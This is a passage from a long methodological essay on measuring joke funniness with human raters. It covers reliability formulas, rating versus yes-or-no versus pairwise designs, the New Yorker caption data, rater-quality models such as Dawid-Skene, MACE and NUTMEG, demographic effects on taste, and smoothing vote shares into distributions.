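Choosing the three writers with the most even spread of ratings also improved agreement. On the scale from 0 to 3, the two strictest writers gave average ratings of 0.35 and 0.51, and a rater who gives mostly zeros provides little information about which jokes are better. Leaving out strict raters also reduces V_rater. The three selected writers' ratings all correlated with one another above 0.70, while correlations among all seven went as low as 0.24. The 0.87 therefore fairly describes these three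 people, but 0.66 is a better guess for three new writers of the same kind. The paper also reports that the averages of the three and of the seven correlate at 0.95, but this is partly because the seven include the three.

The choice of texts also raised the reliability. The two researchers rated 91 candidate texts themselves, replaced a few responses and picked 80 that they expected to divide evenly among the four grades. To get unfunny texts, they had ChatGPT continue a sentence realistically without asking for a joke. Including non-jokes increases V_joke, and with it the reliability. If the true grades were spread evenly over 0, 1, 2 and 3, removing all the zeros would lower the reliability of the three-person average from 0.87 to about 0.78, even if the raters were just as careful.

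An even spread suits *JEST*, which tests whether software can recognize every level of funniness. A team comparing several good joke-writing systems should expect lower reliability from the same writers, because its jokes will be closer in funniness. The benchmark's final labels are medians of the three ratings, but ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of their mean, so 0.87 only approximates the labels' reliability.

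### Ratings, yes-or-no questions and comparisons

Rating scales collect the most information per answer, but people use them differently. One of the seven *JEST* writers gave an average rating of 0.35 and another 1.74. If everyone rates every joke, these differences shift all the jokes' averages equally and don't change their ranking. But a weak joke with generous raters can beat a better one if different people rate different jokes. Subtracting each rater's average from their ratings helps, provided the raters saw similar mixes of jokes.

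A yes-or-no question is simpler. *Memes-as-Replies* (Kohita and Yoshioka, 2026) paired 250 invented social media posts with 400 panels from a Japanese manga to find out which panels made funny replies. The researchers first considered a graded scale, but annotators in a pilot struggled to distinguish degrees of funniness and gave inconsistent ratings. The researchers switched to "funny" or "not funny" and collected five answers for each of the 100,000 pairs. A batch of 50 answers cost 10 yen and took about three minutes, or 3.6 seconds per answer. By comparison, *JEST*'s writers received $50 each for rating 80 texts, about 63 cents per rating.

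The simpler question did not produce agreement. Fleiss' kappa was -0.022, slightly below chance. At least four of the five people agreed on about 42% of the pairs, which Kohita and Yoshioka cite as evidence that the answers are not just noise. But that figure would have been higher, at 56%, if each person had answered at random with a 30% chance of choosing "funny", which is roughly the rate of "funny" answers that the paper's agreement figures imply.

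The paper's tests of language models give better evidence. The replies GPT-5 picked had an average score of 0.325, against 0.255 for random picks, so the answers must contain some shared signal. That signal is very weak, though, and averaging helps little when single-rater reliability is near zero. The paper gives no agreement figures for the pilot, so it is unclear whether the graded scale was any worse.

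Yes-or-no answers also don't record how funny a rater found a joke. Hossain and colleagues object to them for this reason and want scores that can rank many candidate jokes. The share of yes votes can rank jokes, but only by how many people they amuse. A pun that makes everyone smile faintly gets 100%, and a joke that only half the audience finds funny gets 50%, even if that half finds it hilarious.

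Yes-or-no answers carry less detail than full ratings, so they require more raters for the same reliability. If people's reactions follow a bell curve and each person calls the half of the jokes they like better "funny", a single-rater reliability of 0.16 for full ratings drops to about 0.10 for yes-or-no answers. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 then takes 21 full ratings per joke or 36 yes-or-no answers. The yes-or-no question still takes less total time if people can answer it in less than about 58% of the time a full rating takes.

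Asking which of two jokes is funnier removes the problem of some raters being more generous than others, since even a strict rater has to pick one. It can also separate jokes that a coarse scale can't. If someone rates 80 jokes and uses each of four grades equally often, 760 of the 3,160 possible pairs are tied. But those 80 ratings also order the other 2,400 pairs, and comparing each of those pairs directly would take far longer. Researchers can compare only some of the pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model, but they then depend on the model for the rest and still don't learn whether the winning joke is funny.

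For many projects, I expect the best compromise is to have the same raters judge every joke on a short rating scale, then directly compare the jokes whose ratings are close.

### Votes and laughter

Upvotes and recorded laughter are easy-to-collect substitutes for these questions, but their large numbers make them look more reliable than they are. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters react independently. On a forum, early votes make a joke more visible, which affects later votes. In a theater, people laugh partly because others are laughing, and everyone hears the same delivery.

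Suppose the joke accounts for 0.16 of the variance in each person's reaction, the mood of the room accounts for another 0.16, and the rest is individual. Averaging over 500 people in one room removes nearly all of the individual part but none of the room's part, so the reliability can't rise above 0.50 without more rooms. Toplyn and Amir think the best test of their texts would be to have various performers deliver them in different orders to many large audiences, but they ruled this out as too expensive.

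The stand-up dataset from Mittal and colleagues has 36 shows by 32 comedians, so researchers can rarely use it to separate the effect of a comedian's material from that of the audience. After the team muted the laughter, models predicted the laughter ratings better from sound alone (weighted kappa 0.66) than from words alone (0.48). Delivery may matter more than the text, or the muting may have left traces of laughter. Either possibility makes the rating a doubtful label for the written joke.

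Mittal and colleagues validated their software's ratings against three human annotators and found an average weighted kappa of 0.595. The annotators were told to rate the audience's laughter, so this agreement shows that the software measures laughter roughly as people hear it, but not that the clips with more laughter were funnier. Toplyn and Amir nevertheless cite the study as evidence that funniness ratings correlate strongly with laughter.

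### How The New Yorker's readers rate captions

The largest set of humor ratings comes from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released 284,183,913 ratings from 365 contests, each with about 6,000 captions. The magazine's staff first remove captions that are offensive, contain personal information or aren't humorous. Visitors to the website then rate captions as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3).

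An algorithm decides which captions they see. For each caption, it adds a bonus to the average rating so far, and it shows the caption with the highest total. In the basic version, a caption with N ratings gets a bonus of

√(2 ln(4N²) / N)

The bonus shrinks as ratings accumulate, so the algorithm favors captions whose average is either high or still uncertain. A caption that averages 1.2 after 100 ratings has a bonus of 0.46 and a total of 1.66. One that averages 1.5 after 800 ratings has a bonus of only 0.19 but a total of 1.69, so the algorithm picks it next.

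This is an efficient way to find a winner, and it spares visitors from reading thousands of bad captions, but it makes some labels much more precise than others. The top 5% of captions receive about 821 ratings each, and the bottom half about 85. According to conference slides by Zhang and colleagues, the leading captions receive 1,000 to 5,000. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.03 points with 821 ratings and 0.11 with 85. The average rating in the dataset is only 1.21, so captions in the bottom half must be crowded near the bottom of the scale, and much of their order is probably due to chance. It is therefore safer to train models on pairs of captions with clearly different averages.

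The algorithm can also bias the averages downward. A caption with unluckily low early ratings appears less often, so its average may stay too low, while one with unusually high early ratings keeps appearing until further ratings correct its average. This bias is probably small, because even weak captions get about 85 ratings.

The readers' rankings can also be used to test other raters. Zhang and colleagues showed people two groups of ten captions for the same cartoon, one ranked 1 to 10 and the other 1,000 to 1,009, and asked which group was funnier. Workers from Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, chose the higher-ranked group 57.5% of the time. A former cartoon editor of the magazine chose it 94.28% of the time, consistent with 66 correct answers out of 70. The editor is presumably Robert Mankoff, a co-author of the paper, who may have recognized some of the captions.

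Changing the question made less difference than changing the rater. Workers matched the readers' ranking 60.8% of the time when they compared single captions, and 63.7% of the time when they picked the best caption in each group and then compared the two. The second figure fell to 56% when workers saw a description instead of the cartoon.

The workers may have different tastes from the people who rate captions on *The New Yorker*'s website, so these results don't show that the workers were bad raters. An experienced editor is a good choice for predicting what the website's raters will like, but Prolific users' own answers are the right data for finding out what Prolific users like, even when the editor would disagree.

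### More jokes or more raters per joke

With a fixed budget, every extra rater per joke means fewer jokes. Suppose a team can afford 1,000 ratings and R is 0.16. For each way of dividing the ratings, the table shows the reliability of each joke's average and the standard error of the mean over all the jokes. The standard error, given in standard deviations of a single rating, matters when the team wants to know how funny a joke-writing system is overall.

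| Jokes | Raters per joke | Reliability of each joke's average | Standard error of the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.094 |

One rating for each of 1,000 jokes is best for measuring a system's overall funniness, even though the individual labels are nearly useless. The team needs many more raters per joke to learn which jokes are funny or how opinions on each joke are split.

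The calculation assumes that jokes are free. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, question a similar assumption, that every item costs the same to label. If a new joke costs c times as much as a rating, the best number of raters per joke for estimating the overall mean is

k = √(c(1 - R) / R)

If R is 0.16 and a joke costs 20 times as much as a rating because a professional has to write it, k is about 10.

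In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied the same trade-off for tests of AI models. They looked for the number of items and raters that makes an evaluation reproducible, meaning that someone who repeats it gets the same results (Korn and Welty, *Building better AI benchmarks*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five raters per item are too few, and reliable results need at least ten. About 1,000 ratings can be enough with a good split between items and raters. Evaluations that use majority votes do best with many items and fewer raters, while those meant to capture the full range of opinion need more raters per item.

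That pattern matches the table, but ten raters is a low minimum for humor. With an R of 0.16, the average of ten ratings for a joke has a reliability of only 0.66.

A follow-up study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), suggests that even more raters may be necessary. A strict rater tends to be strict about every item, and a simulation that draws new raters for each item leaves this out. The study compared simulations with and without such habits. With one error measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. For a dataset about toxic language, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches of items. Neither dataset is about humor, so the exact numbers may not apply to jokes.

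If one panel rates all of system A's jokes and another rates all of system B's, a difference in how generously the panels rate will look like a difference between the systems, and rating more jokes won't fix this. Each panel should therefore rate jokes from both systems, in shuffled order and without knowing which system wrote each joke.

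## Telling careless labels from differences in taste

The reliability formula counts both slips and individual tastes toward V_rest. A team doesn't have to tell them apart to work out how many raters it needs, but the difference matters a great deal when it decides whether to discard someone's ratings.

Researchers often assume that disagreement between labelers comes from differences in taste. Castro and colleagues took their low alpha for funniness to mean that a machine couldn't give a tweet a single funniness value, which they thought made sense because funniness is subjective. Gruber and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can be circular, because people treat disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

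### Four parts of a rating

We can write one person's rating of one joke as a sum:

rating = overall average + joke + severity + taste + inconsistency

The joke term has variance V_joke, and severity, a person's general strictness, has variance V_rater. The last two terms, taste and inconsistency, split V_rest between them. Taste is a person's stable reaction to a particular joke, after allowing for the joke's general appeal and the person's severity. Inconsistency is the part of the rating that would change if the same person rated the joke again, for example because of a slip or a bad mood.

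Here is an invented example in which the variances of the four parts add up to 1.

| Part of the rating | Variance | Common to two people rating the same joke | Common to one person rating the joke twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke's shared funniness | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rater's severity | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Rater's taste for this joke | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Inconsistency | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

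The correlation between two ratings is the variance they have in common divided by the total. Across many randomly chosen pairs of people, ratings of the same joke therefore correlate at 0.16, while one person's repeated ratings correlate at 0.70. (Correlating two particular people's ratings over a list of jokes gives a slightly higher figure, 0.20, because each person's severity is then constant and drops out.)

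If everyone rates each joke only once, researchers can estimate the 0.16 and the 0.20, but they can estimate taste and inconsistency only as a combined 0.64. A person's repeated ratings would match exactly if the 0.64 were all taste, but would correlate at only 0.36 if it were all inconsistency. Two people's ratings correlate at 0.16 in either case, so adding raters won't separate taste from inconsistency unless some people rate the same jokes twice.

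Comparing a person's ratings of similar jokes can partly separate taste from carelessness. If someone's low ratings of ten puns predict low ratings of ten other puns, beyond what their overall severity explains, then some of the variation that mixes the two must be taste. But this only reveals tastes that apply to a whole kind of joke. A person who loves one particular pun for private reasons will still look inconsistent.

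New raters improve an estimate of an audience's average more than second ratings from the same people do. In the example, if one person rated a joke a hundred times, the average would still have a reliability of only about 0.23 as a measure of what the audience thinks, because repetition doesn't remove that person's severity or taste. Ratings from two new people would give a more reliable average. Repeated ratings are meant to show what the disagreement consists of, and a few are enough for that.

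### Asking the same person twice

The inconsistency variance is half the average squared difference between a person's two ratings of the same joke, taken over all the repeats. For example, if 52 of 100 repeated ratings on a five-point scale are unchanged, 44 move by one point and four move by two, the squared differences add up to 60. Their average is 0.60, so the inconsistency variance is 0.30.

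If the differences follow a bell curve, the margin of error with 100 repeats is about 0.08. A team could collect that many by having 20 people each rate five jokes again. Five repeats give very little information about any one rater, though, because the margin of error would be about 0.38, which is larger than the estimate.

For yes-or-no labels, the same idea means comparing how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others. This would show why the two raters matched on only 70 of 100 jokes. If slips cause all of their disagreement, each will match about 70 of their own earlier answers when relabeling the jokes, whereas if taste causes all of it, each will match all 100.

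Many jokes depend on surprise, so people who remember the punchline may find the joke less funny the second time, a problem most labeling tasks don't have. If second ratings average half a point lower, the mean squared difference in the example rises from 0.60 to 0.85, and inconsistency appears to be 0.43 instead of 0.30. Subtracting the average drop corrects this if ratings fall equally for all jokes. If they fall more for some jokes than others, several people should rate each repeated joke again, so that researchers can subtract that joke's own average drop. Showing the repeated jokes to some new people in the second session would also help, because their ratings won't fall from familiarity.

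Memory can also make raters look more consistent than they are. A rater who recalls giving a joke a 4 may give it another 4 to be consistent. Waiting longer between ratings reduces this problem but gives raters' tastes more time to change.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. This design would also suit jokes. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, while ratings by two different people were that close in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the kind of similarity. Being within one point is a loose standard, since people choosing ratings at random would meet it 52% of the time, but the annotators were clearly more consistent with themselves than with one another.

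For humor, the nearest evidence comes from the 3WD, a psychological test in which people rate jokes and cartoons. It gives each person scores for types of humor, such as nonsense and sexual humor. *TestCat 3WD*, the test's catalog entry, lists correlations between scores from the first and second sittings that range from 0.54 to 0.85, with a median of 0.73. Random clicking could not produce correlations this high, so people differ in lasting ways.

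The 0.73 isn't comparable to the 0.70 in the example, because a test score combines many jokes, which averages out much of the inconsistency. With the example's variances, a person's average over ten jokes would correlate at 0.89 between sittings. The test's lower figure suggests that something, perhaps mood, shifts a person's ratings of all the jokes together from one sitting to the next. Parallel forms of the test, which measure the same thing with different items, have a median correlation of 0.86, which fits this explanation if people took the two forms close together. A researcher who repeats jokes ten minutes apart would miss such shifts and count a passing mood as taste.

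Repeated ratings can't catch every careless rater. Someone who gives every joke a 3 without reading it is perfectly consistent, so in the variance split this looks like a stable and very unusual taste. To catch that person, a team needs questions with known answers.

### Attention checks

An attention check needs a correct answer only for the check itself, not for the other items. It is fair to people with unusual taste if that answer doesn't depend on taste. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included pairs of identical texts, so anyone who rated them as very different had not looked. An instruction such as "choose 4 for this item" works the same way.

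Checks that depend on amusement can fail honest raters. Suppose 90% of an audience finds a joke funny, and a team uses it to test whether raters are paying attention. The check fails one honest rater in ten. If the team uses three such jokes and requires raters to like all of them, it fails 27% of honest raters, assuming reactions to the three are unrelated. The remaining raters will agree with one another more, partly because the team has removed people who didn't share the popular taste.

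Easy checks also let many careless people through. In the data of Meaney and colleagues, each batch of 100 texts included about 20 ordinary jokes, and raters had to recognize at least 60% of them as humor. A rater who tossed a coin for each joke would pass about a quarter of the time, and one who always answered "yes" would pass every time. Including texts that are plainly not jokes in the check would catch raters who always answer "yes".

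### Learning whom to trust from the labels

Other methods need no checks. They estimate how good each rater is by comparing that rater's labels with everyone else's.

The oldest of them in common use is the Dawid-Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and gives each rater a table of error rates, such as how often that person says "funny" when the truth is "not funny". The software starts with labels from something like a majority vote, uses them to fill in each rater's table, and then uses the tables to work out more probable labels. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

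The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose three people who are each right 60% of the time call a joke funny, and two who are each right 90% of the time call it not funny. If both labels are equally likely to begin with, the odds in favor of "not funny" are (0.9/0.1)² to (0.6/0.4)³, or 81 to 3.4, so the model gives that label a probability of 96%.

That is sensible if the question is whether an X-ray shows a fracture. For funniness, "right" only means "in agreement with the estimated consensus". Suppose ten people judge 100 jokes. Eight of them have the same taste and find 50 of the jokes funny. The other 50 include 20 dark jokes. Dana, the ninth, agrees with the eight except that she finds all the dark jokes funny. Carl, the tenth, has the same taste as the eight but labels 40% of the jokes "funny" without reading them.

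Dana and Carl get the same table of error rates. Each labels as funny all the jokes the group likes and about 40% of those it doesn't. Dana's extra votes are all for dark jokes, while Carl's are spread across types, but the model doesn't use the type of joke, so it can't tell the two raters apart.

MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, has the same flaw in a cruder form. It assumes that a rater either knows the one true label and reports it, or is "spamming" and answers from a personal habit unrelated to the item. For each rater, it estimates this habit and the probability of giving a real answer, called competence. A competence of 0.6 and a habit of always pressing "funny" fit Dana's answers best. That describes Carl accurately but not Dana, who read every joke and would give the same answers tomorrow.

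If six of the ten raters had loved dark jokes and four had not, the consensus on those jokes would flip. The four would then receive the poor scores, with a competence of about 0.71 and a habit of pressing "not funny", even though their behavior had not changed.

A second session with the same jokes would distinguish Dana from Carl. Dana would give the same 100 answers. Carl would again press "funny" on about 40% of the jokes he dislikes, but not all the same ones, so about 24 of his 100 answers would change.

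### Strict raters and groups of raters

Some models allow for one kind of difference between people without treating it as error. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each joke a funniness f and each rater a severity s. The chance that the rater calls the joke funny is

P(funny) = 1/(1+exp(-(f - s)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the rater's severity in place of the second joke. A joke with a funniness of 0.4 has a 60% chance of being rated funny by a rater whose severity is 0, and a 35% chance with a stricter rater whose severity is 1. The model can therefore correct for a joke having gone mostly to strict raters, provided enough jokes link the raters to one another.

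The model also assumes that the jokes rank in the same order for everyone. If joke A is funnier than joke B under the model, every rater must be more likely to laugh at A. Dana, who likes 70 jokes while her colleagues like 50, would come out as a generous rater, which is harmless but doesn't show how her taste differs from theirs. Someone who loved the dark jokes and hated the popular ones would fit the model badly. Researchers commonly use poor fit to find careless raters, so they would have to check by other means whether this rater was careless or just had unusual taste.

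*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) keeps MACE's idea that raters sometimes spam, but replaces the single true label for each item with one for each group of raters. The groups might be women and men, or people under and over 40. If women in general dislike a joke and men like it, a woman's "no" no longer counts as evidence that she is spamming.

They tested this on simulated data with 500 items, five labels per item and 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority group. They varied the amount of spam and the share of items on which the two groups truly differed. On average, NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their real competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them.

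The simulation favored NUTMEG because everyone within a simulated group had the same opinion of every item, exactly as the model assumes. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that opinions vary more within real groups. If most of Dana's gender or age group disliked dark jokes, her competence score would be back to about 0.6. She would get a fair score only if the researchers had put people who love dark jokes in a separate group.

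Small groups also take many labels to represent. If a minority makes up 20% of raters and each item gets five raters at random, about a third of the items have no minority rater. In a second simulation, the groups differed on 20% of items and 10% of the labels were spam. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, NUTMEG got 92% of the minority's opinions right with five labels per item. Copying the majority's opinion would have got 80% right, so NUTMEG removed about three-fifths of the errors that copying would have made. When the minority made up only 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. Deliberately recruiting from the small group is cheaper than adding raters at random.

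With real ratings, the benefit depended on the task. Ivey and colleagues trained models on labels cleaned in different ways and checked how closely their predictions matched the spread of answers from new annotators in each group. NUTMEG's labels gave the best results for politeness. For offensiveness, the methods didn't differ significantly, which the researchers interpret as a sign that opinions didn't vary systematically by group. Funniness could resemble either task, but the evidence on age and gender below suggests it is closer to offensiveness.

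### Using people's second thoughts

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that divides a rating into the shared truth about an item, the annotator's own stable interpretation of it, the annotator's general tendencies, and passing lapses. It also has a term for ambiguity, since some items confuse everybody. For example, even careful people might rate a joke erratically if it depends on an unclear pronoun.

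They tried it on natural language inference, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labeled 500 items and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An error can then be defined either as a departure from the consensus, which would count against Dana, or as a label that its own author later rejects, which would not.

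Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth, but their figures support this only weakly. By their criterion, if truths are individual, the variance between label writers and the variance between particular pairs of people should both be much larger than the variance between items. The variance was 0.94 between items, 0.02 between label writers, and 0.23 between pairs. The largest component, at 1.16, was how readily each judge accepted labels in general, which for jokes is closer to a rater's severity than to their taste.

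The annotators were also only slightly less likely to reject their own labels than other people's. The fitted models imply that a typical annotator later rejected about 7% of their own labels, while a typical judge rejected about 10% of all labels. All of these figures are uncertain because there were only four annotators. The researchers add that a consistent pattern between two people doesn't prove a difference in perspective, since the two may share a bad habit or the same training.

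For humor, the design is more useful than this result. Chew and colleagues recommend that future projects have the same people label the same items, collect some repeated judgments and record facts about the annotators. When data are sparse, the model can't reliably separate the sources of variation in the labels, even if the software gives an estimate for each.

| Method | What it treats as true | Data it needs | How it treats Dana |
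|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | The researchers' answer to each check | A few items with known answers | Passes her, unless the check depends on taste |
| Dawid-Skene | One label per joke | Several raters per joke and many jokes per rater | High error rate |
| MACE | One label per joke | Same as Dawid-Skene | Spams 40% of the time |
| Rasch model | One order of jokes for everyone | Raters who overlap on enough jokes | Generous |
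| NUTMEG | One label per joke in each group | A group for every rater, with enough raters from each | Fair only if her group shares her taste |
| Chew and colleagues, consensus version | One label per joke | Raters who overlap, ideally with repeats | Often in error |
| Chew and colleagues, individual version | The label each rater later stands by | Second judgments from the same people | Reliable |

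If a rater disagrees with the consensus on funniness, that is a reason to look at them more closely, but a poor reason to remove them. Failing a check that doesn't depend on taste and contradicting themselves far more often than other people do are much better reasons.

### Does the disagreement follow people?

Inoue (2012) argued early on that it does, in *Human Judgment on Humor Expressions in a Community-Based Question-Answering Service*. He gave computer science students questions from a Japanese website, along with replies that software had flagged as possibly humorous. In one example, a person asked why his computer froze during an online war game, and a reply suggested that the computer was a pacifist. The students rated each reply from 0 to 3 and sorted it into one of four types of humor. Of the 34 students, 28 completed the task properly.

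Inoue concluded that the variation in ratings came from differences in personality, not noise. But he didn't measure anyone's personality or ask anyone to rate a reply twice. The detailed results cover the 13 students who rated one category of questions. Their ratings varied widely, and two students' ratings had little in common with the rest. Those two may have had unusual senses of humor, or they may have been bored. Inoue suggests that they could be removed for consistency, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the variation isn't noise.

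The rating scale may also have added to the disagreement because it combined intent with amusement. A 0 meant that a reply wasn't intended to be humorous, while 1 to 3 measured how funny it was. The types of humor had letters instead of names because Inoue didn't consider them concrete concepts. For the reply that divided the students most, the types received three, one, five and four votes. Two randomly chosen students would agree on its type 24% of the time, slightly less than if they had guessed. Unclear categories could explain this disagreement as easily as differences in personality.

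The 2021 SemEval data are better for testing the idea, because Meaney and colleagues recorded the age, gender and many other characteristics of their raters. Each text had five raters from each of four age groups between 18 and 70. Men gave somewhat higher humor ratings than women, and people aged 26 to 40 were the most likely to give high ratings.

Women tended to give lower humor ratings to texts that seemed generally offensive, while men showed almost no such tendency unless they felt personally offended. The link between offense and lower ratings also grew stronger with age. These are differences in taste, since they concern which jokes people like and not just how generously they rate.

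The gender gap was small, however. When men's average ratings of texts are compared with women's, the men's average is higher in about 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Assuming bell curves and equal groups, gender accounts for about 0.3% of the variance in those averages. Some of the gap may not reflect amusement, because raters could answer "I don't get it", which the researchers counted as 0. On the ordinary jokes, women chose this answer 7.35% of the time and men 5.77%. Women may have understood fewer of the jokes, or men may have been less willing to admit not understanding them.

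Age and gender don't seem to explain much of the disagreement. If they did, people within a group should agree with one another more than people in general do. In the full dataset of 10,000 texts, agreement within age and gender groups was about as low as agreement overall, or lower. An earlier pilot study with 40 raters and 60 texts had seemed to show higher agreement within most age groups.

A single example can make a difference between groups look stronger than the data justify. One joke, which depends on reading "blind" as a verb in "I help blind kids", had an average humor rating of 2.0 among men and 1.3 among women. But it was one of 40 texts picked from thousands because men and women differed most about how offensive they were. If each group had ten raters and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, a gap of 0.7 would often arise by chance.

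### What a rater's background can't predict

Meaney and colleagues also tested whether a model could use this information. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict individual ratings. In some versions, they added a short or long description of the rater to each text. The short one covered details such as age and gender. The long one also included income, politics, religion, sexual orientation and scores for five personality traits.

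The table shows agreement between predicted and actual humor ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa. The validation figures come from data the team used while training the models, and the test figures come from 366 people whose ratings the team kept out of training.

| Type of model | Description of the rater | Validation | New raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the order of the grades | None | 0.54 | 0.50 |
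| Ignores the order of the grades | Long | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Uses the order of the grades | None | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Uses the order of the grades | Long | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The long description greatly raised the validation score but didn't improve the score for new raters, probably because such a detailed description nearly identifies a single person. With 1,456 people in the training data, a model can learn that a certain 22-year-old from California is hard to please without learning anything about 22-year-olds or Californians in general. If validation let a model train on ratings it later had to predict, the model could also have memorized those ratings.

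This is also the closest thing here to a test of Inoue's explanation, and the result doesn't support a simple version of that explanation. The long description included personality scores, but these didn't help the models predict how strangers would rate jokes. A larger sample might reveal an effect, since the models had to find it among many other details.

The failure doesn't show that taste is unimportant. Group averages can differ noticeably even when group membership is a poor predictor of individual answers. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men find a joke funny. If the audience is half women and half men, gender explains only 1% of the variance in people's answers, and someone who predicts "funny" for every woman will be wrong about 40% of them. Those women may have a lot in common with the men who dislike the joke, such as a dislike of puns.

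People's own ratings are probably a better guide to their taste than their demographic group. NUTMEG doesn't require demographic groups, and Ivey and colleagues suggest that researchers could group people by how they label instead, though they haven't tested this. A team could form groups from ratings of one set of jokes and check whether the groups predict ratings of another set. The second set is essential because software will find groups even in random clicking.

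Most humor datasets publish only average scores, so researchers can't use them to tell carelessness from taste. But *CleanComedy* (2024) provides the individual scores of five volunteers for 1,000 jokes in each of two languages, along with the volunteers' age, gender, education and fluency. Researchers could use it to look for people who consistently enjoy the same kinds of jokes. To learn how much of the remaining disagreement is carelessness, they would still have to ask some volunteers to rate a few jokes again.

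## Turning votes into a distribution

Suppose everyone rates joke A 3 out of 5, while half the audience gives joke B a 1 and the other half a 5. Both jokes average 3.0, so they look equally funny in a dataset that keeps only averages. Someone opening a company meeting would probably prefer A, which mildly amuses everybody. A website that shows each visitor ten jokes might do better with B, because half its visitors will love it.

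Asking people to compare the two jokes directly doesn't reveal the difference either. Those who gave B a 5 pick B, the others pick A, and the vote splits evenly, as it would if everyone found the jokes equally funny. Xu and colleagues argue that pairwise choices hide some of the variation in people's judgments, even when a dataset keeps every vote, and that ratings preserve more of it. To tell A from B, a team needs to know what share of the audience gave each joke each grade.

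### How often a majority contradicts its audience

When an audience splits 60/40 on a joke, as with the banker pun, the majority of a five-person panel will contradict the audience's majority about 32% of the time. With 25 raters the chance is about 15%, and with roughly 65 it falls to 5%. The table lists these probabilities.

| Audience's preference | One rater | Panel of 5 | Panel of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
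| 55/45 | 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 60/40 | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 70/30 | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 80/20 | 20% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 90/10 | 10% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Two separate panels of five would give opposite gold labels to a pair that splits the audience 60/40 about 43% of the time. Close splits like this are common when raters agree weakly. For yes-or-no answers about funniness, the single-rater reliability worked out earlier was 0.10. At that reliability, if half of all answers are "funny" and the share of "funny" answers each joke gets follows a bell curve, a majority vote of five raters will contradict the audience's majority on about 30% of jokes, and a majority vote of 25 on about 17%.

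One person's vote on a 60/40 pair is a sample from the audience's preference distribution, with a 60% chance of naming the more popular joke. The majority of a panel of five has a 68% chance of naming it, and the majority of 25 has an 85% chance. Majority labels are therefore samples from a more lopsided distribution, which makes the audience look more united than it is. This complicates Tikhonov and Ivanov's claim that gold labels are often better viewed as samples from a preference distribution. The Humor Arena data they released don't have this problem, because each comparison records one visitor's choice.

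### Estimating the split from a few votes

The simplest estimate of an audience's split is the raw share of votes. If three of five raters find a joke funny, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%. This is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. It contains every audience share p for which the panel's 0.60 lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.60 - p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 - p)/5)

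At p = 0.23, the standard error is 0.19, and 1.96 times that is 0.37, the distance from 0.23 to 0.60. So a three-to-two vote could come from an audience in which three-quarters of people dislike the joke, or one in which nearly everyone enjoys it.

Raw shares are least believable when a small panel is unanimous. Five "funny" votes out of five give an estimate of 100%, which implies that nobody in the audience dislikes the joke, although the interval goes down to 57%. The usual remedy is to add some imaginary votes before calculating the shares. If n people vote, n_j of them choose answer j, and a_j is the number of imaginary votes for that answer, the smoothed share is

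share of answer j = (n_j + a_j) / (n + sum of all the a's)

The imaginary votes come from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible splits representing what a researcher expects before seeing any real votes. With one imaginary vote for each answer, a three-to-two vote gives the majority answer 4/7, or 57%, and a unanimous five gives it 6/7, or 86%. The same formula works for ratings. If five people rate a joke 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the raw shares for grades 1 to 5 are 40%, 0%, 20%, 0% and 40%. Adding one vote to each grade changes them to 30%, 10%, 20%, 10% and 30%.

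Adding one imaginary vote per answer is a convention, and data on rater agreement can provide a better number. For yes-or-no labels, the total number of imaginary votes should be (1 - R)/R, where R is the reliability of a single rater. If R is 0.10, the total is nine. If half of all the answers in the dataset are "funny", each side gets 4.5 imaginary votes, and a three-to-two vote for "funny" becomes (3 + 4.5)/(5 + 9), or 54%. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result. It puts the reliability of five votes at 0.36, so the estimate moves 36% of the way from the dataset's average of 50% to the panel's 60%.

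| "Funny" votes | Raw share | 95% interval | Two imaginary votes | Nine imaginary votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% | 57% | 54% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% | 86% | 68% |
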